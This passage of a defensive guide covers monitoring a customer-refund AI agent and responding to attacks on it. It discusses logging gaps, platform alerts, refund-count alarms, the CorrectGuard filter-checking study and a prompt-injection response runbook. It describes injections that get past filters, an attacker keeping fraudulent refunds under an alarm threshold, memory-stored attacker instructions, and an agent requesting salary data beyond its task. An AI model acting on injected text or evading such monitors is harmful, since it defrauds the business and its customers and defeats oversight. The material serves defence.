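After launch, the organisation needs a record of everything the agent reads and does. *Architecting Trust*, a Microsoft guide (Nagdev and Singh, 2026), recommends logging each decision, tool call, result and response for later investigation.

Bedrock's model-invocation logging records the model's inputs and outputs. It is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. If an organisation turns it on only after an attack, it can't recover the earlier inputs.

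Amazon Bedrock's logs may be incomplete even when logging is turned on. The setting applies to one region and only to calls through the bedrock-runtime endpoint, so the log misses calls made through the newer bedrock-mantle endpoint. A log entry holds inputs and outputs of up to 100 kilobytes each. Larger ones go to Amazon's S3 file storage if the customer has set up a place for them. Otherwise, the log could lack the very long email an investigator most needs.

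The model log shows that the agent requested a refund, but the shop needs the gateway's log and the payment records to find out whether the refund went through. AWS lets the caller add custom tags to each model request. If the harness tags every request with the email's reference number and records that number in the other logs, an employee can trace the email through all of them.

Logs contain customers' data and attackers' text, so only a few people should have access, and any program that displays the logs should treat their contents as untrusted. Google fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-2472, that let code hidden in evaluation results run in the notebook of the person viewing them, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*.

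### Alerts from Defender and Security Command Center

Microsoft Defender raises alerts for Foundry agents once an administrator enables it for the company's Azure subscription. Microsoft lists alerts for jailbreak attempts, phishing and text containing invisible instructions. The jailbreak alerts depend on Prompt Shields, so an attack that gets past that filter won't trigger them. Defender can block some actions by Copilot Studio agents as they happen, but Microsoft describes only near-real-time alerts for Foundry agents, so a refund could go out before anyone has read the alert.

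Google's Security Command Center has detectors for agents running on Google's Agent Runtime. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes some that examine scripts for malicious code and others that search logs for data theft, suspicious access tokens and unusual numbers of refused permissions. Google Cloud also lists a finding for documents imported by an outsider, which could reveal an attempt to poison the shop's policy store. Google keeps no record of the material it analyses for malicious scripts if it finds nothing wrong, so these alerts don't replace logs.

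These alerts are unlikely to catch a €45 refund for an undamaged kettle, so the shop needs alarms based on its own refund counts. It makes about 170 refunds a day, and chance would move that number by about 13 in either direction. An alarm set at 210 would rarely go off by accident, but an attacker could take ten extra €45 refunds a day, about €13,500 a month, without triggering it. Counting only refunds between €40 and €50 would be more sensitive. If there are normally just ten of those a day, another ten would stand out.

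Amazon's and Google's platforms can also score a sample of live traces. Like random checks by employees, this can reveal a gradual decline in quality but will probably miss a single attack.

### CorrectGuard: checking a filter without reading the text

To find out how often a filter is right, someone normally has to read what it flagged and what it let through. Contracts or privacy rules can forbid this, for instance at a software company whose agents handle its clients' mail. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, use a second model to estimate whether each decision was correct:

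$$c(x, \hat{y}) = P(y = \hat{y} \mid x, \hat{y})$$

Here $x$ is the text, $\hat{y}$ is the filter's decision and $y$ is the right answer. The second model learns from public examples with known answers and then scores decisions on private text that no person reads. It doesn't need access to the filter's workings.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 13 datasets, each time holding one back so that the model faced unfamiliar text. They used three open-weight filters in place of commercial ones. On average, the filters were right 58 to 69% of the time and missed about half of the attacks. With the best prompting method for each filter, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 79 to 84% of their decisions.

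However, the method can't reliably estimate how often a filter is right overall. For the models that gave probabilities, average confidence differed from actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. The scores were more useful for ranking decisions. By keeping only the highest-scoring decisions, Faulkner and colleagues could hold the error rate to 10%, but this left 24 to 36% of decisions, and the rest would need a stronger check.

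In a stricter arrangement, no model reads the text either, and the second model receives only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of it. This improved on trusting the filter by at most three points.

The shop that runs the refund agent doesn't need CorrectGuard to measure its filter, because its employees already read customers' emails and can check a random sample. They could use the scores to decide which flagged emails to read first, but in tests of the weakest filter on similar text, the two best methods gave no improvement on a set of email attacks or on a set of ordinary harmless requests.

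### Responding to a suspected injection

Suppose an alarm shows that the agent, while handling one email, tried to refund orders belonging to six different customers.

1. Suspend the agent's identity, so that it can't call any tools, and send new emails to employees. If only payments need to stop, an emergency forbid rule on the refund tool is enough.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials. Disabling an account doesn't always cancel access tokens that the system has already issued. Replace any password or key that the agent could read.
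3. Save the traces, the logs and the original email before anyone tidies up.
4. Find what the agent had read. Start from the first suspicious call and list every email, note and passage in the model's input at that point. Then search the logs for other runs that included the same text.
5. Remove the text from its source, the search index and any memory the agent keeps between sessions. Nagdev and Singh describe an attack that ends with the agent storing the attacker's instruction as a fact for future use. Restarting such an agent would restart the attack.
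6. Reverse its actions, working from the payment system's records instead of the agent's account of what it did. The shop can correct order notes and may recover some refunds. It can't recall a reply, so it has to tell any customer whose details got out.
7. Add the attack to the release test, fix the gap and run the test again. Let the agent answer questions for a few days before returning the refund tool.

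Fast detection matters because the daily limit resets every night. An attack that exhausts a €5,000 limit each day and goes unnoticed for three days can cost about €15,000.

Some of the response can be automatic. In Nagdev and Singh's example, a security agent starts requesting salary data instead of system logs, and Microsoft's monitoring software may then revoke its session token. But an employee should decide whether to suspend the whole agent, because if one flagged email suspended the refund agent, any customer could take it offline.

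The shop should rehearse all this before launch with a harmless test injection, which would show whether the person on duty has permission to suspend the agent and how long it takes to find the email.

### Flaws in the platform's own software

An attacker can sometimes compromise an agent without manipulating the model. On 16 March 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in the AgentCore starter toolkit, software that developers use to build and deploy agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), an outsider might have been able to insert code during the build of a customer's agent, and that code would then run inside AgentCore.

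The Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit failed to check who owned a bucket, a named storage area in S3. MITRE's *Improper S3 ownership verification in Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* (2026) also lists predictable identifiers as a cause, which suggests an attacker could have guessed a bucket's name and created it first. Google had disclosed a flaw of that kind in Vertex AI Experiments a month earlier.

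The Amazon flaw affects agents built after 24 September 2025 with toolkit versions before 0.1.13. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10 on the older version of the standard scale and 5.8 on the newer one. Amazon tells customers to upgrade. Affected customers should also rebuild their agents with the new version, because upgrading the toolkit may not remove code from agents already built.

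Injection filters and model training would not have helped, since the attacker's code doesn't have to go through the model. The code could also use whatever credentials the agent has. The gateway's rules would still limit the code to refunds of up to €50, unless it had another route to the payment system.

The shop should therefore keep a list of the platform software it has installed, with version numbers, and subscribe to each provider's security bulletins. Google fixed the Vertex AI Experiments flaw without any action from customers, but customers had to install the update for the notebook flaw themselves. The list should also include test tools. AWS's *Evaluation Quickstart* uses the same starter toolkit to evaluate agents, so a copy may be on a tester's laptop even if the developers have stopped using it.
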